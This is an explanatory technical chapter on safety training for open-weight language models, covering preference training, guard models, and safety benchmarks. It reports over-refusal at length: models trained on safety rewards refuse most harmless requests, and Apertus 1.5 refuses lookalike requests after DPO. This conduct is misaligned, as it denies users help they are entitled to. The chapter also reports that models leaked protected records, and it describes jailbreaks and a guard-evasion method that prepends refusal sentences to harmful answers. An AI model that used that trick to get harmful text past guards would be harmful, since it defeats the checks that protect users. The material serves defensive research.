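Most safety training uses English, and a model that has learned to refuse a request in English may not recognise the same request in another language or dialect. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025), most of them from the Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, studied Singlish, an English-based creole with elements of Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They used SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B adapted to Southeast Asian languages, which had no safety training of its own.

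The researchers put harmless and toxic posts from a Singaporean forum and from Reddit into 21 conversational templates. They did this rather than translate an English safety set because translation can miss local slang and mixed phrases. Ten of the templates led to unsafe answers even when filled with harmless posts, so the researchers left those out of the harmless half. GPT-4o wrote the refusals using a list of offensive Singlish terms, and the researchers used SEA-Lion's own answers for the harmless requests. Each training run used 25,000 examples, half of them harmless.

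| | Before | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic requests that got a toxic answer | 50.5% | 9.8% |
| Toxic requests refused | 9.3% | 98.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.2% | 1.2% |

SFT lowered the model's average score on general tests by about 3%. Preference training then reduced the share of toxic answers to 8.7%. The abstract reports a 99% reduction in toxicity, but a fall from 50.5% to 8.7% is a reduction of 83%.

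After SFT, the refusal and toxicity rates for toxic requests add up to more than 100%, so at least 8.3% of those requests got an answer that counted as both a refusal and toxic. The toxicity classifier may have flagged refusals that repeated the offensive terms. If so, the model was safer than the toxicity rate suggests. But the test requests came from the same dataset as the training requests, so the model may recognise them more easily than requests from users.

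Singlish also shares much of its vocabulary with English, which the model already knew well. For a language less closely related to English, a developer would first need a judge that works in that language. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag a violent threat in Portuguese but scored it 0.9 points higher for violence, on a scale from 0 to 1, after Apertus translated it into English. English is also not always the safer language. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* found that the smaller Apertus model had a stereotype rate of 35% in German and 19% in English, while the larger one had a rate of 25% in English and only 7% to 9% in other languages.

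## Training on preferences without making the model refuse too much

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model only the answers it should copy. Preference training also shows it answers to avoid, so a developer can target a particular mistake. If the model refuses when someone asks how to kill a frozen program, the developer can pair that refusal with instructions for closing the program and label the instructions as the better answer.

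### How DPO works

Direct preference optimization needs a request *x*, a preferred answer *y*₊ and a rejected answer *y*₋. The loss is

−log σ( *β* [ log( π(*y*₊|*x*) / π₀(*y*₊|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*₋|*x*) / π₀(*y*₋|*x*) ) ] ).

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a whole answer, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A larger *β* keeps the model closer to the frozen copy, because a small change then makes the loss low.

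In an invented example, the preferred answer explains how to kill the frozen program, and the rejected one is an apology. Before training, their log-probabilities are −40 and −20. The apology starts out more probable, partly because it is shorter. After some training they are −35 and −25. With *β* = 0.1, the value inside σ is

0.1 × [(−35 + 40) − (−25 + 20)] = 1.

Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. It was 0.69 at the start, when the two models were identical. Yet the apology is still about 22,000 times as probable as that exact set of instructions. The DPO loss measures change from the starting point, so a model can have a low loss and still refuse.

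If someone had labelled the apology as the better answer, the loss would be 1.31 and training would push the model back towards apologising, so how the developer produces the labels matters a lot. Ordinary DPO uses a fixed collection of pairs. In online DPO, the model writes several new answers to each request during training, a judge model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the pair.

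### Why a reward for safety alone teaches refusal

Reinforcement learning scores each answer separately, so it needs no preference pairs. Suppose the reward is 1 when a guard model labels an answer safe and 0 otherwise. A refusal earns 1 almost every time. A real answer has an expected reward of *q*, the probability that the guard model labels it safe, so it can at best match a refusal. Guard models sometimes flag harmless answers, so *q* is slightly below 1 even for many innocent requests, and the model gains by refusing those too.

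Alibaba's Qwen team demonstrated the problem in its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The team trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on harmful requests from WildJailbreak and used its own guard model to score the answers. Before training, it had Qwen3-4B answer each request eight times and dropped requests whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, because they provided no contrast between safe and unsafe answers.

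One version of the reward was 1 if the guard model labelled both the model's reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. A second version added a helpfulness score *h* from another model:

- min(−10, *h*) if the reasoning or answer was unsafe
- min(−5, *h*) if the answer was a refusal
- *h* in all other cases.

So refusing was usually better than giving an unsafe answer, but a safe answer with some useful content could be better than either. The table gives percentages, and its last four columns show results on tests of chat quality, mathematics, programming and science.

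| Mode and reward | Safe (Qwen judge) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refused | Arena-Hard | AIME | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, before training | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
| Direct, safety only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| Direct, combined | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Reasoning, before training | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
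| Reasoning, safety only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| Reasoning, combined | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

With the safety-only reward, the model learned to refuse nearly everything. The general tests barely showed this because mathematics and programming problems rarely look suspicious, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed it.

The combined reward fixed the excessive refusals, but the science score in reasoning mode fell by almost five points. The two judges' safety scores also differed, by about 12 points in direct mode. A flat refusal is easier to grade than a reply that gives the user some help.

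The safety test had 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones, and the Qwen team doesn't specify which of them the refusal rate covers. If it covers them all, the safety-only model in direct mode refused at least 64% of the harmless requests, and the combined-reward model refused almost none of the harmful ones. The second result would fit that model's training, which used only harmful requests and penalised even justified refusals.

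### How Apertus 1.5 learned to refuse

In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) tracked the two Apertus 1.5 models through every stage of post-training. They measured over-refusal on the hard part of OR-Bench, a set of requests that resemble harmful ones but are meant to be harmless. They also reported scores for recognising toxic text (ToxiGen), avoiding stereotypes (BBQ) and following the Swiss AI Charter.

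| Model and stage | OR-Bench, refused | ToxiGen | BBQ | Charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, SFT | 3.6% | 53.8 | 62.9 | 33.4 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 73.3 | 67.4 | 34.3 |
| 8B, DPO | 79.0% | 81.9 | 67.8 | 56.8 |
| 8B, charter training | 81.5% | 81.7 | 67.6 | 66.7 |
| 70B, SFT | 2.9% | 77.7 | 65.7 | 41.7 |
| 70B, reinforcement learning | 24.7% | 83.8 | 68.1 | 50.9 |
| 70B, DPO | 67.6% | 86.8 | 80.5 | 72.2 |

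About 16,000 of the 3.7 million text conversations used for SFT (0.4%) were refusal examples, about a tenth of Olmo 3's share. Most came from an existing safety dataset whose answers sometimes refused harmless requests and sometimes complied with dangerous ones. The team used a safety version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to rewrite the answers and a large Qwen model to check them.

The next stage was reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct mathematical answers, programs that passed their tests and replies that followed formatting instructions. None of the rewards measured safety, yet the 70B model's refusal rate rose from 2.9% to 24.7%, and its average answer shrank from 367 tokens to 253. Xu and colleagues don't give a cause.

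The largest increase came with DPO. Its 246,000 requests came from Olmo 3's preference data, including about 26,000 from the safety datasets WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix and CoCoNot. The 8B model wrote 12 answers to each request, and Qwen3.6-27B scored them for helpfulness alone. Online DPO on its own made the 70B model's answers short and brittle, so the team first trained it with ordinary DPO on answers from 24 other models. That version of the loss divides each log-probability by the answer's length, which makes the differences much smaller, and it uses a *β* of 25 instead of 0.1.

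Surprisingly, a judge that scores only helpfulness can teach a model to refuse. The judge was told to look for correct and informative answers, and its instructions didn't mention harm. But when Xu and colleagues ran it with the same instructions on RewardBench 2, a test of how well models grade answers, its scores agreed with the test's preferred answers 92% of the time in the safety category. In the data for ordinary DPO, a larger Qwen model's scores for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following were also strongly correlated, at 0.84 to 0.92.

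The helpfulness score therefore seems to measure something closer to overall quality, including safety. If refusals of suspicious requests score well, online DPO selects them as the preferred answers, and the model learns to refuse similar requests. This could explain much of the increase, but the team did not test this explanation.

Finally, the 8B model went through a stage of charter training on 8,354 safety-related requests. The model answered a request, and Qwen3.6-27B compared the answer with the charter and wrote advice on improving it. The team added this advice to the prompt, recalculated the probability of each token in the original answer, and trained the model to produce similar probabilities without the advice. The stage took 117 steps and two hours.

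Xu and colleagues describe charter training as the most direct source of the model's safety behaviour, but it added only 2.5 points to the refusal rate. They left it out of the 70B release because it seemed to make the model worse at mathematics. After the release, they traced the problem to inconsistent tokenizer settings.

### What the refusals bought

Xu and colleagues warn that some of OR-Bench's hard requests may properly deserve a refusal, so they treat the results as a trend and not as an exact rate of over-refusal. This can't explain most of the 8B result. Suppose half of the requests deserved a refusal and the model refused every one of them. It would still have refused

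(81.5 − 50) / 50 = 63%

of the rest. The same calculation gives 35% for the 70B model. The team also found in manual testing that the models often declined requests that merely looked harmful.

The gain in safety is harder to measure, because the team published results for harmful requests only for the finished models. On HarmBench, a set of such requests, the new 8B model complied with 26.5%, compared with 35.2% for Apertus 1.0. For the 70B models, the rates were 29.1% and 31.9%. Changes in pretraining may account for some of these modest improvements. The new 8B model complied with only 1.3% of direct harmful requests but 31.5% of those using jailbreaks written by people, so it had apparently learned to refuse openly harmful requests much better than disguised ones.

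A request can also be harmful without sounding alarming. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* tested models with invented personal records, such as those in a hospital's patient portal, and instructions not to disclose other people's data. The user then quoted a false social security number or diagnosis for someone else and asked the model to correct it. The 8B model disclosed protected data in 96% of these requests and the 70B model in 95%, compared with 26% and 4% when the user asked for the data directly. The paper also finds that later training stages do not consistently improve safety.

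The team tracked over-refusal during development, but the only safety tests that guided its work on the alignment stages were ToxiGen, BBQ and WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge. All three use multiple-choice questions, so they cannot measure whether a model refuses too often. The 8B model's average score across 37 development tests rose at every stage, from 47.3% to 55.0%.

### Ways to reduce over-refusal

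One way to reduce over-refusal is to add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which worked for López-Ávila and colleagues in SFT. In preference training, the developer can mark a helpful answer to these requests as better than a refusal, but the labels have to be right. The Apertus preference data probably included many such requests, since about half of WildJailbreak is harmless. If the judge gave refusals of them high scores, adding more of these requests would have made over-refusal worse.

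Scoring helpfulness as well as safety worked for Qwen3-4B, but scoring helpfulness did not prevent over-refusal in Apertus. The two projects used different models, methods and tests. But the reward in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* detected refusals separately and capped their score at −5, so a high score from the judge could not cancel the penalty. A developer could apply such a cap only to harmless requests, to avoid penalizing justified refusals.

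A model can also give a partial, safe answer, for example by leaving out quantities. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI researchers described in 2025, encourages this by rewarding answers for being safe and useful, instead of training the model to choose between full compliance and refusal based on the request alone. Partial answers suit dual-use questions well, but each one requires a judgement about how much is safe to reveal. For questions about weapons, a clear refusal may be better.

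Other methods target the model's internal activity. Liu and colleagues, who studied the stock phrases in safety data, found that training on a large share of such data concentrated the variation in a model's activity along a few directions. When they added a penalty for this concentration to the training loss, false refusals fell by more than 35 percentage points. Developers can also shift a finished model's activity away from refusal, but it is hard to do this only for harmless requests, because the same kind of change can disable refusals altogether. The Apertus team made versions of its models with refusals disabled to test what they could do.

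### How much the labels matter

Pairs and rewards both depend on someone, or more often some model, deciding which answer is better. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, examined how reliable those decisions are. They had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a kind of form for each request and answer. It records the topic and nine yes-or-no judgements, such as whether the user wants step-by-step instructions and whether the answer is a refusal. Eight written rules then place the answer in one of five categories, listed here from best to worst:

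1. helpful compliance
2. justified refusal
3. partial compliance
4. unjustified refusal
5. harmful compliance.

The answer in the higher category becomes the preferred one. Anyone can recompute the label from the saved form and see which entry decided it. When a model simply picks the better answer, it leaves no such record.

The audit found that labels often depend on details that should not matter. In an earlier version of the procedure, the model filled in the form for the request and the answer together. In 291 of 481 pairs, it described the same request differently depending on which answer came with it. Lyu and Rahmani changed the procedure so that the model read each request once, on its own, which reversed 65 of the 465 labels they kept. Replacing Llama with GLM-4.5-Air reversed or removed 56 labels, and replacing it with Mistral Large reversed or removed 69.

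They then used DPO to train Gemma 4 12B on the 465 pairs, repeating the training with five random seeds. Refusals fell from 45.2% to an average of 40.8% on the 1,319 borderline requests in OR-Bench's hard set, a drop of about 58 refusals. Refusals on a separate set of 655 toxic requests fell from 86.1% to 85.0%, a drop of about seven.

In a second experiment, Llama also judged the answers directly, without the form. Its labels differed from the rule-based ones on 93 of 443 pairs. After training with the rule-based labels, Gemma's refusal rate on the hard set was 40.5%. With the direct labels it was 45.6%, about the same as before training. The results for toxic requests did not differ detectably. The standard deviation between seeds on the hard set was about 0.4 points, so changing a fifth of the labels affected the refusal rate far more than chance variation in training did.

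This doesn't prove that written rules are generally better than a judge. Lyu and Rahmani chose the pairs using the rule-based system, and the variation across seeds reflects only the randomness of training on one set of pairs. They also detected refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases in the first 400 characters, so they did not measure whether the additional answers were helpful or safe.

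The rules can mislabel safe answers. If a request concerns a sensitive topic and asks for a method, they count any informative answer as harmful compliance, even one that offers a safe alternative. Training on these labels would teach a model not to give partial, safe answers.

Lyu and Rahmani also compared the model's forms with the judgements of six people on 200 requests. The model marked 43 requests as asking for step-by-step instructions when the most common human answer was that they did not, and it never made the opposite mistake. On a sensitive topic, such an error can make an unnecessary refusal look justified. The model failed to fill in the form for eight requests, all among the 22 harmful ones about self-harm, and instead refused or encouraged the user to seek help. A developer who discards failed labels would therefore lose over a third of the examples in a category where a bad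 answer could lead to someone's death.

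## Adding a separate filter model

After several stages of training, the smaller Apertus 1.5 model still complied with nearly a third of harmful requests that used human-written jailbreaks. A separate guard model that checks requests and answers gives operators another chance to stop a harmful answer.

### How a guard reaches a verdict

Most guards are language models fine-tuned on labelled requests and answers. The deployer's software gives the guard some text and a list of hazard categories, and the guard writes a short verdict. Meta's Llama Guard 4 writes either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by a code for each category involved, such as S9 for chemical, nuclear and other indiscriminate weapons. If the verdict is "unsafe", the software blocks the text, replaces it or passes it to a person.

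The verdict comes from a probability. If the guard's raw score for the next word is *u* for "unsafe" and *s* for "safe", then

*p*(unsafe) = e^*u* / (e^*u* + e^*s*).

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) uses whichever word is more likely, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. A deployer can set a different threshold.

Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* model card says that checking requests stops harm early, while checking answers gives the model a chance to handle a bad request safely. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking requests prevented more unsafe answers but also led to more refusals. Checking requests also can't catch harm that first appears in the answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer drifts into how to make a poison.

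Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for text that some services would allow and others would not. To find such text, the Qwen team trained stricter and looser versions of the guard and applied the label where these versions disagreed. A deployer can block controversial text (strict mode) or allow it (loose mode). The 8-billion-parameter guard's F1 score on requests from the ToxicChat test was 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode, but on requests from the Aegis test it was 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. Much of a guard's score therefore depends on whether its definition of harm matches the test's.

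### Checking an answer while the model writes it

Chat services usually display an answer as the model writes it, so a guard that checks only the finished answer may flag something the user has already read. Qwen3Guard also comes in a streaming version that scores each token as it arrives.

To train the guard, the Qwen team had to find where each unsafe answer became unsafe. They cut the answers off at successive tokens and had several models continue them. They looked for the first point where at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a larger model classified the text so far as already unsafe. In use, the guard raises a flag only after two suspicious tokens in a row. In about 86% of 813 test answers, the first flag fell in the sentence where human annotators thought the harm began. The guard scores about two F1 points lower than the version that reads the whole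 answer.

After a flag, the software can go back and have the model try again instead of ending the conversation. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a system that does this up to five times. It raised Qwen3-4B's share of safe answers from 47.5% to 85.7% without changing the model's weights. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens.

Lenin and colleagues found that a streaming guard can learn to ignore the answer. In their first training set, 98% of the unsafe answers were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well by judging the request alone. When they gave it a safe and an unsafe answer to the same request, it classified only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. They then trained a copy on 106,043 new answers, built around matched pairs, and averaged its weights with the original's. The average F1 score on six tests rose from 72.8 to 83.6.

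### Four open guard models

WildGuard (2024) is the older research standard. Llama Guard 4 (2025) is the newest Llama Guard listed in *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark that covers many guards. The table's F1 scores are for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard. Qwen3Guard's two English scores are for strict mode, while its multilingual score uses whichever mode did better on each part of the test.

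| Guard | Parameters (billions) | Languages | Hazard categories | F1, English requests | F1, English answers | F1, answers in 17 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6, 4 or 8 | 119 | 9 | 86.2 | 83.6 | 77.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 8 | 14 | 75.9 | 68.9 | 53.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 or 120 | Not specified | Set by the deployer | 88.1 | 80.9 | 80.0 |
| WildGuard | 7 | English | 13 | 85.8 | 81.4 | 63.5 |

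Lenin and colleagues, who make a competing guard model, collected these scores from other developers' reports. The scores for gpt-oss-safeguard come from a different report than the others, and its multilingual score comes from a slightly different test set, so small differences in scores mean little.

Llama Guard 4's low scores are harder to dismiss. *RealGuard* (2026) also ranks it well below WildGuard and Qwen3Guard at classifying answers. The scores may be low partly because it always applies Meta's policy, as *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) points out. Meta avoids comparisons with other guards for this reason. But even on Meta's own test, Llama Guard 4 caught only 69% of unsafe English answers and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. In seven other languages, it caught 43% of unsafe answers.

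A guard with a high F1 score can also raise many false alarms. *Exstill* (2026) tested guards on OR-Bench's thousand hardest harmless requests that look harmful. Two sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged 73% to 82% of them, and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 90.5%. The paper's own two guards flagged 7% and 15%, although the larger one came within a point of Qwen3Guard's F1 scores on other tests. Some of these requests may deserve a flag, but that can't explain the wide gap between guards.

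The test labels are sometimes wrong too. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by one version of their guard and attributed 19% to mislabelled test items and 18% to disagreements over policy.

A small guard model may be enough for many deployers. The smallest Qwen3Guard scores 81.3 on English answers, only 2.3 points below the largest. On the same system, Oblakov and colleagues measured a typical delay of 37 milliseconds per check for the smallest and 153 milliseconds for the largest.

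### Policies written at run time

Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard learned what counts as harmful from labelled examples, so a developer has to retrain them to change the definition. gpt-oss-safeguard reads a written policy along with the text, reasons about how the policy applies, then gives a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) suggests that a gaming forum could use the model to find posts about cheating. If the model flags the wrong posts, the forum can rewrite the policy.

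OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports tests that gave each model several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if every verdict was right. The 20b model scored 43.6% and the 120b model 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for OpenAI's general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking. Accuracy on individual policies can be much higher than these scores suggest. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a guard that was right 85% of the time on each would score about 44%.

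OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still do better than a reasoning filter, and that the reasoning takes a lot of time and computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing power. The reasoning may help a deployer spot a badly worded rule, but OpenAI warns that it can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy.

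A smaller model can also follow written policies. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a guard with 3 billion parameters that gives a score without writing out its reasoning. Its F1 score on a test of adapting to different policies was 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard.

### What a threshold costs

In a hypothetical example, a company uses an open-weight model to answer 100,200 customer requests a day, 200 of them harmful. A guard model checks every request.

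| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless blocked per harmful caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 120 (60%) | 200 (0.2%) | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 170 (85%) | 1,400 (1.4%) | 8.2 |
| 0.2 | 190 (95%) | 5,000 (5%) | 26.3 |

The middle false-positive rate is realistic: in *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a version of Llama Guard rejected 11 of 805 ordinary requests, or 1.4%.

A stricter setting blocks more harmless requests for each extra harmful one caught than the last column suggests. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 catches 20 more harmful requests and blocks 3,600 more harmless ones, or 180 for each extra harmful request caught. That might be acceptable if the harmful requests were about weapons, but it would be hard to justify if they were for rude jokes. The ratio also depends on how common harmful requests are. With 2,000 a day instead of 200, the same guard at a threshold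 of 0.5 would block fewer than one harmless request for each harmful one caught.

The company could do better by adding a second, slower guard, much as OpenAI uses small classifiers to select the inputs for its reasoning model. At a threshold of 0.2, the first guard would send 5,190 requests to the second, about 5% of the traffic. If the second guard cleared 90% of the harmless ones and flagged 95% of the harmful ones, the company would block 500 harmless requests and catch about 180 harmful ones. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because if one guard misclassifies a request, another is likely to as well.

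### When a refusal makes a harmful answer look safe

Developers often collect safe answers from models that refuse harmful requests, and harmful answers from models without safety training. In August 2026, *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues) showed how this can mislead a guard. WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard, contains 21,286 answers to harmful requests. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, all labelled "harmless". In a second dataset, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful".

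Even if every one of those labels is correct, a guard trained on them can do well by treating refusal wording as proof of safety. That rule fails on answers that apologise and then give the harmful information anyway. Such answers can appear without an attacker. The WildJailbreak paper reports that some were found when an older fine-tuning set was cleaned.

Feng and colleagues added a single refusal sentence to harmful answers and changed nothing else. They tried three refusal sentences and, for comparison, three others, such as a statement that Paris is the capital of France. The table shows the share of 282 harmful answers for which adding at least one of the three sentences at the start changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless.

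| Guard | Refusal sentences | Other sentences | Refusal sentences, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% | 8.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% | – |
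| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% | – |

WildGuard originally caught 67.4% of these answers, but adding the refusal sentences made it miss more than half of those. On a second test set, a refusal at the end of the answer changed its verdict 59.4% of the time. More complete refusals had a stronger effect. On the first set, "I cannot" alone changed 4.6% of WildGuard's verdicts, while a full apology and refusal changed 37.7%. Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family.

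Five of the guards also report whether an answer is a refusal. When a refusal sentence changed Qwen3Guard 8B's verdict to harmless, its refusal label also changed in only 19% of cases. The model often classified a harmful answer as safe while still labeling it as compliance.

The two Nemotron guards were barely more sensitive to refusals than to the other sentences. Their training data included 5,200 extra safe answers, many of which explained the danger or offered an alternative instead of just refusing. This fits the explanation, but the guards differ in other ways too. A more direct remedy is to train guards on answers that refuse and then comply, labeled as harmful. Lenin and colleagues did this for HaloGuard 2.0, which Feng and colleagues did not test.

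Feng and colleagues repaired each guard without retraining it by switching off the internal components most associated with the error. They switched off between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components they examined. Across the seven repaired guards, the average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The guards also caught 76.7% of the unmodified harmful answers, up from 71.6%. Their average F1 score barely changed, so they probably flagged more harmless answers as well.

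The study did not include Llama Guard 4 or gpt-oss-safeguard. An attacker also would not be limited to three fixed sentences. With six sentences, the failure rate for the unrepaired GuardReasoner 1B rose to 28.1%. WildGuard may also count some harmful answers as safe when researchers use it to grade other models.

### Running a guard with an open-weight model

A guard helps deployers who want to prevent harm, but offers no protection when someone runs the model without it. The business that operates the service should normally run the guard, because it sees the requests and answers and knows who its users are. A company that hosts open-weight models for other businesses can also protect many services by running a guard. The original developer usually sees none of this traffic, but can publish a guard along with its policy and error rates. Deployers need to choose the guard's threshold using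 their own traffic, including plenty of harmless requests.

Developers usually package a guard as a separate download, with instructions for formatting the text it checks. Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard use the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while Llama Guard 4 uses Meta's own licence. According to TechInformed, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard fits on a graphics processor with 16 GB of memory. SecurityWeek reports that Meta released Llama Guard 4 alongside LlamaFirewall, a tool that coordinates several guards and can detect insecure code. Mozilla.ai offers a library that returns guard verdicts in a standard format, but according to its documentation page *Llama Guard*, the library leaves out Llama Guard 4 because that model needs extra software for images.

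A deployer can replace a guard without retraining the main model. If someone discovers a new jailbreak after the weights are public, the developer can release a better guard, but it will protect only the services that install it. Publishing a guard's weights also lets attackers practise against it in private. Oblakov and colleagues did not test their guard against such attacks.

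## Measuring the harm that remains

Filters, refusal training and guard models all let some harm through, and a developer needs to know how much before releasing the weights. No single test can measure this, because a model may refuse a plain request but answer a disguised version of it, or behave well in English but badly in Serbian. Developers therefore run several tests, each with its own metric.

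### The order of testing

Automatic tests are cheap, and a developer can repeat them after every change to the training, so it makes sense to start with them and leave expert testing until the developer has a model that might be released.

| What to test | Example | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | HarmBench | Safe answers to 320 harmful requests |
| Disguised harmful requests | WildJailbreak-Test | Refusals of 2,000 harmful requests worded as jailbreaks |
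| Harmless lookalikes | XSTest | Right decisions on 250 harmless requests and 200 harmful ones |
| Toxic continuation | ToxiGen | Non-toxic output after ten toxic sentences about a group |
| Bias | BBQ | Correct answers to multiple-choice questions that invite a stereotype |
| Privacy | Invented personal records | Replies that reveal another person's details |
| Other languages | PolyGloToxicityPrompts | Toxic continuations in seven languages |
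| Expert manual testing | No fixed set | Whether an answer would really help someone do harm |

Ettinger and colleagues ran the first five tests, as described here, on Olmo 3, and Xu and colleagues ran the multilingual test on Apertus 1.5. Neither team used a dedicated privacy benchmark such as ConfAIde.

SORRY-Bench, an alternative for the first step, measures how many of 440 plain requests a model fulfils, with ten requests for each of 44 kinds of harm. The hard set of OR-Bench, on which Apertus 1.5's refusals rose steeply, is a harsher alternative for the third step. A model can't offset its refusals on this set by also refusing harmful requests.

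Safety scores from different reports are hard to compare, even for the same model, because two teams can use the same benchmark name for different tests. The smaller Apertus 1.0 model scored 100% on ToxiGen in Ettinger's tables and 70.4% in Xu's. Ettinger and colleagues asked the model to continue a list of toxic sentences and checked what it wrote, while Xu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test whether it could recognise toxic text. On HarmBench, the model gave harmful answers to 20.7% of requests in Ettinger's tables and 35.2% in Xu's, at least partly because Xu's version added jailbreaks written by people.

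### Olmo 3's uneven scores

The table compares the scores of two versions of Olmo 3 on the same tests with those of K2-V2, a fully open model from another group, LLM360. All figures are percentages, and higher is meant to be safer or more useful.

| Test | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Olmo 3 7B Think | K2-V2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, safe answers | 94.9 | 75.4 | 99.7 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful requests refused | 69.1 | 39.0 | 99.6 |
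| WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered | 98.0 | 98.8 | 5.7 |
| DoAnythingNow (a well-known family of jailbreaks), refused | 75.2 | 23.4 | 100.0 |
| XSTest, right decisions | 93.2 | 90.9 | 87.9 |
| BBQ, correct answers | 79.0 | 89.2 | 89.7 |
| ToxiGen, non-toxic output | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| WMDP, wrong answers | 45.5 | 42.7 | 35.6 |

The Think model looks perfect on ToxiGen, but it refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful requests in DoAnythingNow. ToxiGen in this form is too easy to be informative, since nearly every model in Ettinger's tables scored above 99%. OpenThinker3 7B, one of the exceptions, still scored 97.4% but refused only 0.3% of the disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak.

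K2-V2 has the best scores on harmful requests because it refuses almost anything that looks like a jailbreak. It answered only about 14 of the 250 disguised harmless requests. Its XSTest score of 87.9% barely reflects this. If all 450 XSTest requests count equally, K2-V2 made about 396 right decisions, so it must have answered at least 196 of the 250 harmless requests even if it refused every harmful one. XSTest's harmless requests contain alarming words but no disguise, and K2-V2 evidently reacts to the disguise. Ettinger and colleagues average the two WildJailbreak scores, which gives K2-V2 about 53% and the Instruct model about 84%.

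A training stage can also improve a model's result on one safety test and worsen it on another. As the Instruct model went from supervised fine-tuning through preference training to reinforcement learning, its HarmBench score rose from 87.7% to 94.3% and then 94.9%. Over the same stages, the share of disguised harmful requests it refused fell from 80.9% to 72.5% and then 69.1%. The share of disguised harmless requests it answered rose from 88.1% to 98.0%, so it had become more willing to answer disguised requests of both kinds.

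The last row reports WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. Ettinger and colleagues count wrong answers as safer, so a model can improve its score by having less knowledge overall. Xu and colleagues report WMDP accuracy without saying whether higher or lower is better.

Ettinger and colleagues held out only four safety tests when making training decisions: ToxiGen, BBQ, WMDP and the jailbreak test StrongReject. They checked the others repeatedly during development, which tends to inflate the final scores on those tests.

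### What a perfect score allows

A perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a model gets 300 harmful requests and handles all of them safely. If its true failure rate is *p* and the requests are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%.

If a model passes a safety test of *n* requests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. A developer therefore needs about 300 requests to rule out a failure rate of 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1%. SORRY-Bench has only ten requests for each kind of harm. By the exact calculation, a model that passes all ten in one category could still have a true failure rate of nearly 26% there.

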